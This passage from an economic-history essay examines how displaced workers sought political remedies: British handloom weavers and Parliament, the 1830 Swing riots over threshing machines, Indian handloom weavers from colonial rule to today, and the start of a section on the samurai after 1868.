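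*The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, goes further and argues that the distress of 1813 had nothing to do with machinery, because weavers' wages had fallen so low that manufacturers saw little to gain from buying power looms. This is compatible with Allen's argument because the two describe different years. High pay around 1800 made the machine worth developing, and low pay a decade later gave employers less reason to buy it.

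The weavers' skill was scarce only while the cotton industry grew faster than new weavers could learn the work. Allen calls their high pay a rent, meaning an extra return on something in short supply. In the wage formula, newcomers lowered the replacement cost of a weaver before machines did. As power looms became faster in the 1820s and 1830s, they removed any chance that a trade boom would restore the old premium.

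### Why so many stayed

Handloom weavers stayed in the trade as their pay fell. About 240,000 were at work in 1820, and there were still between 200,000 and 250,000 in the early 1830s, according to most inquiries, when a working day could last 14 to 16 hours.

Weavers seem to have stayed at the handloom more because they had few other openings than because they valued their independence. In 1820 power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people, and they preferred women and children, who cost less and whom managers found easier to control. Farming already had too many workers. John Maxwell, the weavers' main spokesman in Parliament in the 1830s, said that other trades pitied the weavers but kept them out for fear of being dragged down to the same level. Landes instead blamed stubborn men who preferred independence to better-paid factory discipline. Status did matter to weavers, who sold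 cloth and decided when to work. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that to enter a mill was to sink from a "self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant.

Weavers who stayed also lost status. In an 1835 debate printed in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, the MP for Belfast recalled that the weavers' quarter of his town once had whitewashed houses and little flower gardens. He said the houses were now filthy, and families in rags were ashamed to be seen in public.

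Thompson claimed that handloom weaving disappeared because old weavers died, some of them early from poverty, and nobody replaced them. Other historians dispute when and why it disappeared. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* finds many early deaths in east Lancashire parish records from 1826, but notes that surprisingly little research has tested the claim.

### What the weavers asked for, 1799 to 1823

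The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the government did not enforce such laws against employers, and that factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill in the area.

Weavers did obtain one law in these years. The MP George Rose recalled in an 1804 debate, recorded in Hansard, that journeymen and masters had petitioned together for a way to settle disputes. Parliament set up arbitration for the cotton trade, but it did little for wages. Parliament amended the law in 1804 without giving the weavers what they wanted, and *The Industrial Revolution* judges the second version no more successful than the first.

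In 1807 the weavers began to petition for a legal minimum wage. A petition from Oldham, recorded in Hansard in February 1808, described a wage cut without precedent even in bad times. That May, Rose, by then a minister, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a minimum wage bill, but made clear that he did not believe in it and was acting at the weavers' request. Speaker after speaker opposed it, though most expressed sympathy. They argued that a minimum would create no extra work and that masters would dismiss all but the best weavers. The Chancellor of the Exchequer thought it better for the weavers to be disappointed after a discussion than without one. Rose withdrew the proposal the same day.

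Some employers supported the weavers. Rose said that the masters consented to the bill. Peel doubted this, but a witness from Bolton told a parliamentary committee that the town's leading manufacturers generally wanted a minimum. *The Industrial Revolution* blames small masters with little capital for most of the price-cutting. The committee still reported firmly against a minimum. Weavers went on strike that year, and in Royton, near Manchester, they and their neighbours appealed to their fellow countrymen about "our mutual distress" in a handbill now in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*.

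When the Lancashire weavers petitioned again in February 1809, Davies Giddy opposed the petition as soon as it arrived. According to Hansard, he did so out of "lenity to the petitioners themselves", because he did not want to raise false hopes. In the same year Parliament awarded Cartwright £10,000 after he complained that others had copied his power-loom patents.

The Luddites, who began smashing machines around Nottingham in November 1811, were mainly stocking knitters. Klein writes on the website History that the war had disrupted their trade and that men had begun wearing trousers instead of stockings. In 1812 the movement reached Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, quoted by O'Hare in the *New European*, called Luddism "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally strike could still make it expensive for an employer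 to replace them. The government sent in troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Also in 1812, weavers discovered that they might not need a new law, because a 1563 statute already allowed magistrates to set wages. They asked the magistrates to use it. Parliament repealed the statute's wage clauses in 1813 and, in 1814, its apprenticeship rules, which had limited entry to many older trades. About 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, and the authorities jailed strikers.

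After these refusals, more weavers concluded that they had to change Parliament. Pay disputes and a strike in 1818 merged with the campaign to extend the vote. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand reform. Magistrates sent in cavalry, who killed more than a dozen people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament passed new restrictions on public meetings and did not extend the vote.

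David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, entered Parliament in the same year. He told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but in 1821 he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*. Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind, since he had rejected much the same argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. He had since sat on a committee on poor relief and seen the weavers' protests. The explanation is plausible, though no document shows the moment he changed his mind. If it is right, Ricardo drew a sound general conclusion from a case in which machinery had so far caused only part of the distress.

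Ricardo's change of mind did not help the weavers. In May 1823 handloom weavers from Stockport asked the Commons for a minimum wage and for compensation for the work they had lost to machines. According to Hansard, Ricardo said in the debate that machinery could harm the working classes as a whole, because it put more labour on the market without a matching rise in demand. But he opposed any law against machinery, since foreign competitors would go on using it. He advised workers to improve their position through forethought and prudence, so that the supply of labour would not exceed demand. The House took no further action on the petition.

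### From the 1826 riots to Chartism

Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, which made it legal for weavers to form unions. But a union could do little for a trade that anyone could enter and that machines were beginning to take over. The number of power looms was rising faster than ever before when a financial crisis struck in late 1825. By the following spring, weavers in east Lancashire who had work earned between 5 and 8 shillings a week, and food prices were high.

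From 24 to 27 April 1826, crowds went from mill to mill in east Lancashire and destroyed power looms. The Open University describes a disciplined campaign that spared people and other property, and interprets it as a message to a government that had ignored every petition. That interpretation may overstate how united the crowds were in purpose, but it fits their choice of targets. The protest won the weavers no protection from the power loom, and ministers refused to subsidise them, arguing that employers would respond by cutting wages further.

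The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men, but few weavers had enough property to qualify. After more than 112,000 people had signed petitions, a select committee of the new House of Commons spent two years on the weavers' case and recommended a law to regulate wages. In 1835, the government opposed Maxwell's request to introduce a bill. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, wondered whether anyone had read the committee's three large volumes of evidence, and said that the bill would prolong a "delusion".

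Opponents of the bill had a serious economic argument. John Bowring, an MP who favoured free trade, argued that if the law set a price of 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9, the weaver would take the 9 and the law would fail. Bowring had been in Lyons during a recent uprising by silk weavers, and he said employers there had broken an officially approved list of minimum prices within a week. Because there were far too many weavers, a minimum price would probably have raised pay for some and put others out of work.

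That argument did not apply to compensation. Parliament had recently voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and William Gillon, another supporter of the bill, challenged the government to propose the same sum for the weavers. Shared among 250,000 weavers, it would have been £80 each, or about five years' earnings at 1830 pay. The government made no such proposal. Other MPs recommended cheaper food, lower taxes and better training in design, and one, Edward Baines, told weavers to put their children into other trades. The minimum wage bill never became law.

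A royal commission then investigated the weavers again and reported between 1839 and 1841. Its only direct remedy was to advise them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By then many weavers supported Chartism, a mass movement that demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and other reforms of Parliament. The Chartists presented petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second with more than three million signatures. The Commons refused to consider the first two, and the third also failed.

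### Did the weavers lose their voice?

Weavers never had much influence in Parliament, even when their skill was in demand. Fewer than a tenth of men could vote before 1832, and in 1808 Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers, although some of their employers supported it. Britain needed weavers then as much as it ever would. Almost no power looms were in use, and weavers' pay had been high as recently as 1806. Cotton was becoming one of the country's largest industries, growing from about 1 per cent of national income in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13.

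The weavers' history fits poorly with the claim that people hold political power while the economy needs their work. Demand for their work brought them good wages until the trade became overcrowded. It did not bring them the vote or a minimum wage. They did lose some old legal protections in 1813 and 1814, but these had been little use in practice, and Parliament removed the wage clauses as soon as weavers tried to rely on them.

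Parliament gave the weavers more of a hearing as they became poor and their bargaining power disappeared. They got one afternoon's debate in May 1808, then a two-year committee and a royal commission between 1834 and 1841. But they were hardly more successful in getting the state to act.

Property and votes explain Parliament's choices better than usefulness does. MPs said the law could not fix prices, yet the Corn Laws kept up the price of grain for the benefit of landowners, who dominated Parliament. The MP George Robinson pointed out this inconsistency in 1835. Slave owners received their £20 million because the law had treated the people they enslaved as property. Weavers could not claim their skill as property in the same way, though Lord Dudley Stuart, who seconded Maxwell's motion, called labour the poor man's capital.

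The weavers' case also counts against Schoppa's suggestion that governments make concessions to people who cannot leave. In the mid-1820s about 40 per cent of the people of east Lancashire were handloom weavers, with few other jobs available to them. They rebelled, as Schoppa would expect, but the government made no concessions. It had soldiers to restore order and did not need the weavers' votes.

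Handloom weavers helped build the campaigns for a wider franchise, which may have done more for later workers than for the weavers themselves. The reform of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, but by then few handloom weavers remained in the cotton trade. It is hard to say how much the earlier campaigns contributed to that reform.

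## English threshing labourers and the riots of 1830

Four years after weavers destroyed power looms in Lancashire, farm labourers across southern and eastern England began to break threshing machines. Threshing means beating harvested grain to loosen it from the husks. Labourers did it by hand in barns, with a hinged stick called a flail, and the job lasted through much of the winter, when farms had little other work. It took stamina more than rare skill, so threshers stood to lose paid work in the hardest months of the year rather than extra pay for skill.

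Threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, according to Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020). Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. It was expensive and unreliable, but later models improved, and farmers bought them faster after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Women and boys could do much of the remaining work. The machines had no measurable effect on summer unemployment, when farmers still needed men for the harvest.

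Attacks on machines began in east Kent in August 1830 and spread along the roads. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Rioters also burned barns and haystacks and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented leader who gave the riots their name. In much of Surrey and east Sussex, labourers broke few machines and instead demonstrated for higher wages and more generous poor relief (Griffin 2009, *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*). Bad weather and a poor harvest had made conditions worse, and revolutions in France and Belgium were in the news.

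### Did the machines cause the riots?

To separate the effect of threshing machines from other causes of the riots, Caprettini and Voth collected evidence of where the machines were. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm with a machine was for sale or to let, or because a manufacturer had listed its customers. They added machines from official farm surveys and compared the result with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one or more. After adjustment for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots.

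That comparison could understate the effect of threshing machines on rioting if farmers avoided machines where they feared arson, or overstate it if some unrecorded local condition encouraged both machines and riots. The count also misses most machines. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting. Economists call this an instrument, and theirs was the soil. Early machines paid only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils, because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Nobody had chosen the soil to suit the mood of the labourers. If parishes on heavy soil had both fewer machines and fewer riots, and soil influenced riots only through machines, then dividing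 one difference by the other gives the effect of a machine. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a similar parish with none:

riots per machine = 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is about sixteen times the simple estimate. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to the faults of the simple comparison, but the machines cannot have caused 6.4 riots each. Their data contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, and at that rate the machines would have caused some 3,800 riots. The undercount of machines probably explains much of the excess. If the records included only one machine in nine, as the advertisements did in the parishes under attack, a difference of 0.034 recorded machines represents about 0.3 real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per real machine.

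The method also depends heavily on the assumption that soil affected rioting only through the machines. Soil made little difference to the number of recorded machines, so the method divides by a small number, 0.034, which multiplies any other influence of soil on rioting by about 29. For example, wheat districts might have suffered more from a bad harvest. Caprettini and Voth found no link between heavy soil and poor relief, population density, the share of farm workers or unrest before 1830, which makes such an influence less likely. The machines therefore probably caused riots, but the number of riots per machine is uncertain.

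### Nearby towns and lost commons

Labourers rioted less over machines where they could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the farther half. They interpret this as labourers leaving instead of protesting, since a man who could walk to a town with jobs had less reason to risk prison by rioting.

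Enclosure had the opposite effect. It turned common land, where many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep, into private fields. Each machine was associated with more riots where landowners had enclosed more of the land before 1820, presumably because families there had only wages to live on. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, since they come from simple comparisons. The soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

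The scale of the loss also mattered. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth points out that most inventions since the Industrial Revolution have each displaced only a few per cent of the workforce. Threshing had employed a large part of the farm workforce for months, so the machine took work from whole villages at once.

### What the rioters won

Many labourers won higher pay or relief in the autumn of 1830, but farmers soon began to reverse these gains. Griffin describes several Sussex parishes that cut wages again early in 1831. At Billingshurst, farmers agreed among themselves to pay married men 10 shillings a week and single men 6. That November, 100 labourers went to the parish authorities to demand 2 shillings a day for married men. The parish had 99 men out of work, many of whom lived on potatoes and slept in outhouses.

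Local officials sometimes gave way. On New Year's Day 1831, paupers from Herne in Kent marched to Canterbury to complain about their poor relief. The magistrates ordered the parish to pay them 13 shillings and sixpence a week, although its officers protested that they could not afford it. The morning after a fire at Guilden Morden in Cambridgeshire, the parish met to discuss raising wages. A visiting official objected that a rise at that moment would reward arson.

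The riots drove some threshing machines out of use, at least for a while. But Harvey of Barham, a farmer whom machine-breakers had targeted in October 1830, had a working machine the following July, when another crowd destroyed it. An early version of the soil study, Caprettini and Voth (2017), *Rage Against the Machines*, reported a more lasting effect: in areas with riots, the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades. The explanation may be that a farmer who bought a machine risked losing his barn as well. Low wages could also explain the slowdown, since they give farmers less reason to buy machines, and the finding does not appear in the abstract or conclusions of the version published in 2020. If the finding holds, labourers kept some winter work that they would otherwise have lost, though at wages that farmers had already begun to cut.

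The state punished the rioters severely. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19 and commuted the rest, according to Executed Today's *1832*. The government sent temporary courts called Special Commissions to five of the worst-affected counties. These passed 227 of the death sentences, but only five of those they condemned were hanged. Ordinary courts were more willing to hang people, and in the south-eastern cases Griffin describes, all the men they executed had been convicted of arson. Estimates of the number transported to Australia and Tasmania range from 447, in the University of Warwick's *Captain Swing*, to 481, in the encyclopedia entry *Swing riots*, which also counts more than 700 people imprisoned.

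Griffin found that these sentences mainly changed the form of the protests. Historians had long believed that the sentences ended them. For 1831 he counted nearly eleven times as many arson attacks in the south-east as the standard history, Hobsbawm and Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969), had listed. An arsonist acting alone at night ran less risk than a crowd breaking machines, but he could not negotiate a wage. By late 1833 the protests had dwindled to scattered incidents.

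### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots may have done more for people who took no part in them than for the rioters. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830. Most constituencies were small market towns in farming country, while most of the large industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office under Earl Grey in November 1830. Their reform bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

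Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the elections of 1830 and 1831, held before and after the main unrest. Each nearby riot raised reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points, after adjustment for earlier Whig support and other local differences. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect. Later riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, which suggests that riots had not simply broken out in places that already leaned towards reform.

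Reformers' share of the seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the two elections. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of that 13.7-point rise to the riots, but their figures imply closer to a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each, these account for 4.5 points. Their other methods produced effects two to five times as large. One used walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, as an instrumental variable, on the grounds that news of the riots travelled by road.

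*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by Aidt and Franck, found that violence in towns had some influence on how members voted in the one-vote division of March 1831, but rural violence had none. Petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more. This is compatible with the economists' earlier result, because most members did not live in the places they represented, whereas voters in a market town could see the smoke. The labourers' riots therefore helped the bill at the election, but it still had other stages to pass. The House of Lords rejected it in the autumn of 1831, and it became law in June 1832 only after unrest in the industrial towns and a royal promise to create new lords if necessary.

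The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to tenants who paid at least £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2 or 3 per cent of the population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Farm labourers did not get the vote, but many of the new county voters were tenant farmers, whose machines and haystacks the rioters had attacked. This fits the theory that rulers extend the vote to prevent a revolt, provided they can do so by winning over the middle class and leaving the rioters out. Grey's government pressed for reform while punishing the riots more firmly than its Tory predecessor had. The University of Warwick's account suggests that the government's support for reform won it public backing for the crackdown.

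Many labourers wanted the vote. Griffin found that they joined political unions even in small villages. These local societies campaigned for reform, and in some places for votes for all men. Informers told the Duke of Wellington that as many as half of Hampshire's labourers were involved. When employers at Chilbolton dismissed thirteen union members in October 1832, the official in charge of poor relief refused to help the dismissed labourers. Farmers still needed labourers for the harvest, but that did not get the labourers the vote, and it gave them little protection against a farmer who could do without them until summer.

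### The Poor Law of 1834

The labourers had rioted partly over poor relief. Each parish supported its poor from a local tax on property, and southern parishes often topped up low wages or paid men who had no winter work. A royal commission investigated the system and asked parishes what had caused the riots. Aidt and Franck report that 300 of the 410 causes it recorded were low wages or unemployment, and the rest were agitators or beer shops.

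Parliament nevertheless made relief harsher. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions under a central commission, which tried to stop payments to able-bodied people outside the workhouse. Life in the workhouse was meant to be worse than that of the poorest independent labourer. Whigs and Tories agreed that such a reform was needed, and Aidt and Franck list it among the measures after 1832 that favoured the existing elite. Enforcement varied, and many parishes kept paying some relief to people at home.

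The law made the loss of threshing work more damaging for labourers. In the wage formula, parish relief had been their outside earnings in winter, so cutting it lowered the minimum a farmer had to offer. The machine had already lowered the maximum he would pay. At Andover in Hampshire, one of the counties at the centre of the riots, workhouse rations fell so low that inmates ate the marrow from old bones they were supposed to crush for fertiliser. The scandal broke in 1845 and led to closer supervision of workhouses.

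Labourers were also punished for organising peacefully. In 1833 six labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset formed a society to resist wage cuts. Unions had been legal since 1824, so in 1834 the authorities prosecuted the men for swearing a secret oath and transported them to Australia. The government pardoned them two years later. Most male farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

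## Indian handloom weavers, 1800 to today

India's handloom weavers lost customers to the same Lancashire mills that ruined Britain's weavers, but India was under foreign rule until 1947, and throughout the nineteenth century its rulers kept the market open to British cloth. As in Britain, few weavers could vote. India's national movement later made hand-made cloth its emblem, and the constitution of 1950 gave every adult the vote. Handloom weaving had almost disappeared from Britain by then, but it still employs millions of people in India.

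### How far the trade shrank

Before 1800, Indian and English cottons had roughly equal shares of the West African market, which was important to both. After the 1820s English exports far exceeded Indian ones, and Indian weavers also lost customers at home to cheap mill cloth. The historian Amiya Bagchi estimates that at least a million textile workers in Bengal lost their jobs between 1809 and 1828 (cited in Zuhad Hai, *The Politics of Obsolescence*, 2022).

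Some historians describe a steep decline in handloom weaving under colonial rule, while others see a smaller fall and a strong revival (Wielenga 2016, *Repertoires of Resistance*). Figures from the economic historian Tirthankar Roy partly support both views (reproduced in Hai's slides, also called *The Politics Of Obsolescence*). He estimates that production of handloom cloth roughly halved during the nineteenth century, from about 1,270 million square yards to about 650 million, then tripled to about 1,950 million by the middle of the twentieth.

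Spinning mills destroyed hand spinning in India, as they had in Britain, but they helped handloom weavers survive by supplying them with cheap yarn. Many weavers specialised in cloth that mills could not easily copy. Rai (2021), in *Communities of skill in the age of capitalism*, describes weavers who moved from the town of Mau to Banaras in the eighteenth century and became known there for satin and heavy, expensive silks. Survival varied by region. In 1901 Madras had 13 handloom weavers for every 1,000 people, while Bengal, once the more famous producer, had about 4.

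Output rose, but the weavers did not regain their independence, and bargaining power passed to the people who controlled the yarn. In the early nineteenth century, most South Indian weavers owned a loom and controlled their own work, and many bought their own yarn. By the twentieth century, most depended on merchants or on master weavers, prosperous members of the trade who supplied yarn and paid them a wage to weave it. In a 1939 survey cited by Wielenga, about 31 per cent of weavers in the Madras Presidency were hired workers and another 47 per cent wove under contract. When sales fell, the master weaver could cut wages or stop supplying yarn.

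### Protest under colonial rule

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, South Indian weavers bargained by leaving. A group with a grievance might dismantle its looms, move to a place outside the ruler's control and negotiate the terms of its return. Rulers drew revenue from trade and competed for artisans, so they often gave way. This resembles the case in Clark and colleagues' game where protest works, because the weavers had somewhere to go and the ruler wanted them back.

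The English East India Company, a trading company that had become a government, took away the weavers' option of moving to a rival ruler's territory. By the first decade of the nineteenth century it controlled nearly all of South India, so few rival rulers were left. Its courts also treated collective withdrawal by weavers as a breach of contract.

Weavers turned to petitions, strikes and mass meetings. In July 1816 several thousand men, women and children from weaving households gathered on a hilltop near Vizagapatam to complain about the brokers who handled the Company's orders. They accused the brokers of holding back part of the weavers' advances and paying the rest in overpriced grain and tobacco. Officials dispersed the crowd and refused to recognise any association of weavers. The weavers then sent delegates, who stayed in Madras for months until the Company agreed to an inquiry. Their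 leader, Immandy Ammanah, produced accounts written on palm leaves and cross-examined the brokers.

The longest campaign was against a tax on looms. Weavers in Kanchipuram believed that the Company had exempted them in the 1780s, and from 1834 they petitioned every authority up to the Company's directors in London. After they lost in 1843, an official seized some weavers' property, and about 2,000 people took it back. When he returned with a hundred armed men, he faced 6,000 people with sticks and stones. Troops put down the revolt, and the weavers agreed to pay but kept petitioning. An official investigation in 1861 led to the abolition of the whole class of taxes to which the loom tax belonged, and Wielenga gives the Kanchipuram weavers part of the credit.

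So people without a vote did get a colonial government to abolish the loom tax. But the tax was a minor source of revenue that some officials already wanted to reduce, and abolishing it did nothing to limit competition from British cloth. In the United Provinces of northern India, Rai emphasises how Muslim Julaha weavers survived more than how they confronted those in power. The weavers relied on community networks, new designs and the unpaid work of their families.

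Unions spread among South Indian weavers in the 1940s, when yarn was scarce. Master weavers overstated how many looms they had to get larger rations, then sold the surplus on the black market. The unions helped bring in ration cards for weavers and won seats on many of the district boards that checked the cards. In 1945 about 50,000 people attended a weavers' conference in Madurai. By then the weavers' main opponents were often members of their own caste.

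### Who gained from the symbol

*To revive India's industries* (Patel, 2024) traces the idea of reviving Indian industry to nineteenth-century schools, exhibitions and associations. The idea became a popular cause in 1905, when the British divided the province of Bengal. Nationalists responded with the Swadeshi ("of one's own country") movement, which called on Indians to boycott British cloth and buy Indian cloth. The ruin of India's weavers was one of the nationalists' main arguments against British rule.

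Buyers responded, and by 1911 purchases of Indian cloth had doubled relative to European cloth, Hai (2024) reports in *Adjusting to Obsolescence*. But Indian mills also made cloth, so these figures do not show how much of the new demand reached handloom weavers.

Mohandas Gandhi later narrowed the symbol to khadi, cloth spun and woven by hand. Most handloom weavers used mill yarn, so their cloth did not qualify. Gandhi also wanted everyone to spin and weave as a patriotic duty. Rai argues that this undermined the weavers' claim to expertise, since a skill that everyone should practise no longer belongs to one trade. Before independence, hand-made cloth gained much more status than the people who made it for a living.

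### Weavers who moved into farming

Economists and political scientists usually expect displaced workers to lose interest in protection once they find other work. Hai's 2022 paper tested this on 360 towns that had specialised in weaving before British rule. The opportunity to leave weaving came from the American Civil War, which cut off Lancashire's main supply of raw cotton. The price in Liverpool rose from about 7 pence a pound in February 1861 to more than 31 pence in July 1864. Indian towns could profit if they had suitable soil and a railway to a port, and many weavers there took up farm work. Hai measured each town's opportunity as follows:

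opportunity = soil suitability × sum for 1857–75 of (India's cotton exports that year ÷ the town's cost of reaching a port that year)

To measure support for protection, Hai counted newspaper reports of Swadeshi events in 1905, most of them public meetings. The paper compares towns that differ by one standard deviation in opportunity, after adjustment for population, location and other differences. Towns with more opportunity:

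- had farm wages 2.7 per cent higher in the 1870s and about 3.5 per cent higher in the 1890s;
- were 2.3 percentage points less likely to be weaving centres in 1900, when 6 per cent of the towns still were;
- were about 10 points more likely to hold a Swadeshi event, compared with an average of 22 per cent.

The towns that prospered were therefore more active in a protectionist movement. They had been no more likely than other towns to join the revolt of 1857, which suggests that they were not already more rebellious.

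Hai offers two explanations. One is lost status. Weaving was the hereditary work of particular castes, so a weaver who took up farming could earn more and still feel a loss of rank. In line with this, the effect was stronger in districts where more members of weaving castes had left the trade. The other is landlord power. Weavers could put pressure on merchants by stopping work, while tenant farmers often owed money to a landlord who set their terms. The estimated effect was about five times as large in areas where the British had given landlords control of the land. Hai urges caution about this result because the test leaves out provinces such as Bengal, where land tenure hardly varied, and because the British had often kept landlords where they were already powerful.

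The 2024 version differs in both design and explanation. It covers about 1,500 towns, whether or not they had a history of weaving, and measures how much closer railways brought each one to a major port between 1855 and 1900. Since railways did not reach towns at random, Hai simulated 1,000 alternative networks to adjust for each town's chance of a good connection. A one-standard-deviation improvement in port access raised the probability of a Swadeshi event by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with an average of 11 per cent.

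Districts with better railway connections had no fewer working weavers, but they had more people from weaving castes, who had probably moved there to find work. They also had larger urban and literate populations. Hai now argues that educated townspeople turned the former artisans' resentment into an organised campaign. Hai found no evidence that railways also encouraged meetings of the Khilafat movement, a campaign after the First World War to protect the Ottoman caliphate, which suggests that educated townspeople were not enough by themselves. The comparison is loose, though, because the Khilafat movement began among Muslims and had a religious aim.

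Both versions measure where people held meetings, not what former weavers thought. Most adults who left the loom in the 1860s had died by 1905, and speakers and reporters could reach a railway town more easily. The slides also show that in towns with no record of specialising in weaving, the cotton boom raised the probability of a Swadeshi event by about 7 percentage points, when only 7 per cent of those towns held one. This estimate is less precise than the one for weaving towns, but larger relative to the share of towns that held an event. Prosperity and good connections may therefore have made towns more politically active in general, with the weavers' sense of loss adding to the effect. Even so, the results count against the belief that better-paid work is enough to end demands for protection.

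### Protection after independence

The new constitution gave the weavers the vote, which British weavers had lacked, and they were numerous enough for politicians to want their support. Handloom weaving remained India's largest industrial employer until 1985, according to Roy's work as cited in the slides. From 1953 a levy on mill cloth funded aid to handlooms and khadi. Much of the aid went through cooperatives, which supplied members with yarn and sold their cloth so they did not have to rely on merchants. High tariffs kept out foreign competition and still averaged 91.5 per cent on textiles in 1990.

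The weavers who worked for wages got far less. Madras had passed laws in 1948 to protect workers in small workshops, but the state soon exempted most handloom weavers from them. According to Wielenga, it exempted independent weavers' establishments in 1950, those that used family labour in 1952, everyone on contract or piece rates in 1953, and workshops with three or fewer employees in 1954. Labour tribunals ruled that weavers could not claim bonuses or continuous employment, on the grounds that their employers could not afford them. The state wanted to preserve the handloom industry, and cheap labour helped the industry survive. Weavers in Tamil Nadu, which had been part of Madras, first won a cash bonus in the 1970s. Until then, employers had given them some cloth at the festival of Deepavali.

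The strongest protection came in 1985, when Parliament passed a law allowing the government to reserve certain textiles for handlooms. The first list had 22 articles, including many kinds of sari, towel and bed sheet. Power-loom owners challenged the law in court and delayed its enforcement until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. In 1996 the government cut the list to 11. Inspectors struggled to police the many small power-loom workshops, whose owners and workers were also voters.

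Even perfect enforcement of reservation would have done little to raise weavers' pay. In the wage formula, reservation raises the cost of replacing a weaver by forbidding employers to use a machine instead. But an employer can still replace one handloom weaver with another, and if the second weaver has no better work, the wage stays low. British weavers had the same problem before power looms spread.

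Official support has since become more symbolic. In 2015 the government made 7 August National Handloom Day, after the date the Swadeshi movement began in Calcutta. In 2020 it abolished the All India Handloom Board, where weavers' representatives could formally advise ministers. The budget for 2026–27 proposed a National Handloom and Handicraft Programme to combine and strengthen existing schemes.

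The national handloom census of 2019–20 counted 3.5 million weavers and allied workers, down from about 6.5 million in the mid-1990s. Nearly three quarters were women. About two thirds of the households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, or roughly 70 dollars at the time. Some weavers thrive in particular markets by developing new products, as Mamidipudi points out in *Crafting knowledge, weaving theories*, but most remain near the bottom of the economic and social order.

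Weavers' votes and the prestige of hand-made cloth probably saved many weavers from having to give up the trade. Both shaped policy from the first years of independence, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Low wages also helped handlooms compete with machines, as they did in Ulster's linen trade. Democratic politics brought Indian weavers subsidies, cooperatives and products reserved for handlooms, none of which British weavers obtained from Parliament. It did not restore the premium their skill had once earned, and many women weavers still cannot live on their weaving income alone.

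## The samurai after 1868

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, and until 1868 they also governed the country. Over the next eight years a new government replaced them with conscripts, ended their hereditary pay and forbade them to wear swords. Lower-ranking samurai had led the 1868 revolution and ran the new government, so the samurai, unlike the weavers of Britain and India, lost their privileges through the decisions of their own class. Some samurai families kept power for generations, but many fell into poverty.

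### Warriors who worked as officials

By the 1860s most samurai had little to do with fighting. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) explains that regional lords, the daimyo, had moved their warriors off the land and into towns during the civil wars of the sixteenth century. When peace came in the early seventeenth century, the daimyo kept the warriors on salary and turned them into civil servants. As a result, the 250 to 300 domains the daimyo ruled under the shogun, Japan's military ruler, had more officials than they needed.

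Rank still followed the order of the old army. A capable man of low birth might draft a domain's policies, but a superior had to present them. In the early nineteenth century, some domains short of money gave such men more power because these men knew how to develop new crops and goods for sale.

*The Samurai Disestablished*, by Sakeda and Akita, describes the career of Abei Iwane, a samurai of the Nihonmatsu domain. He studied Confucian thought and Japanese literature as well as swordsmanship and military strategy. His father was the domain's chief fiscal officer, and Abei spent about ten years in the domain's office in Edo, now Tokyo.

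Conscription and modern rifles devalued fighting skills that most samurai seldom used. Their main loss was a hereditary stipend, which a family received whether or not anyone needed it to fight. Their other skills, such as keeping accounts and running a district, were about to become more valuable.

### How the government ended their privileges

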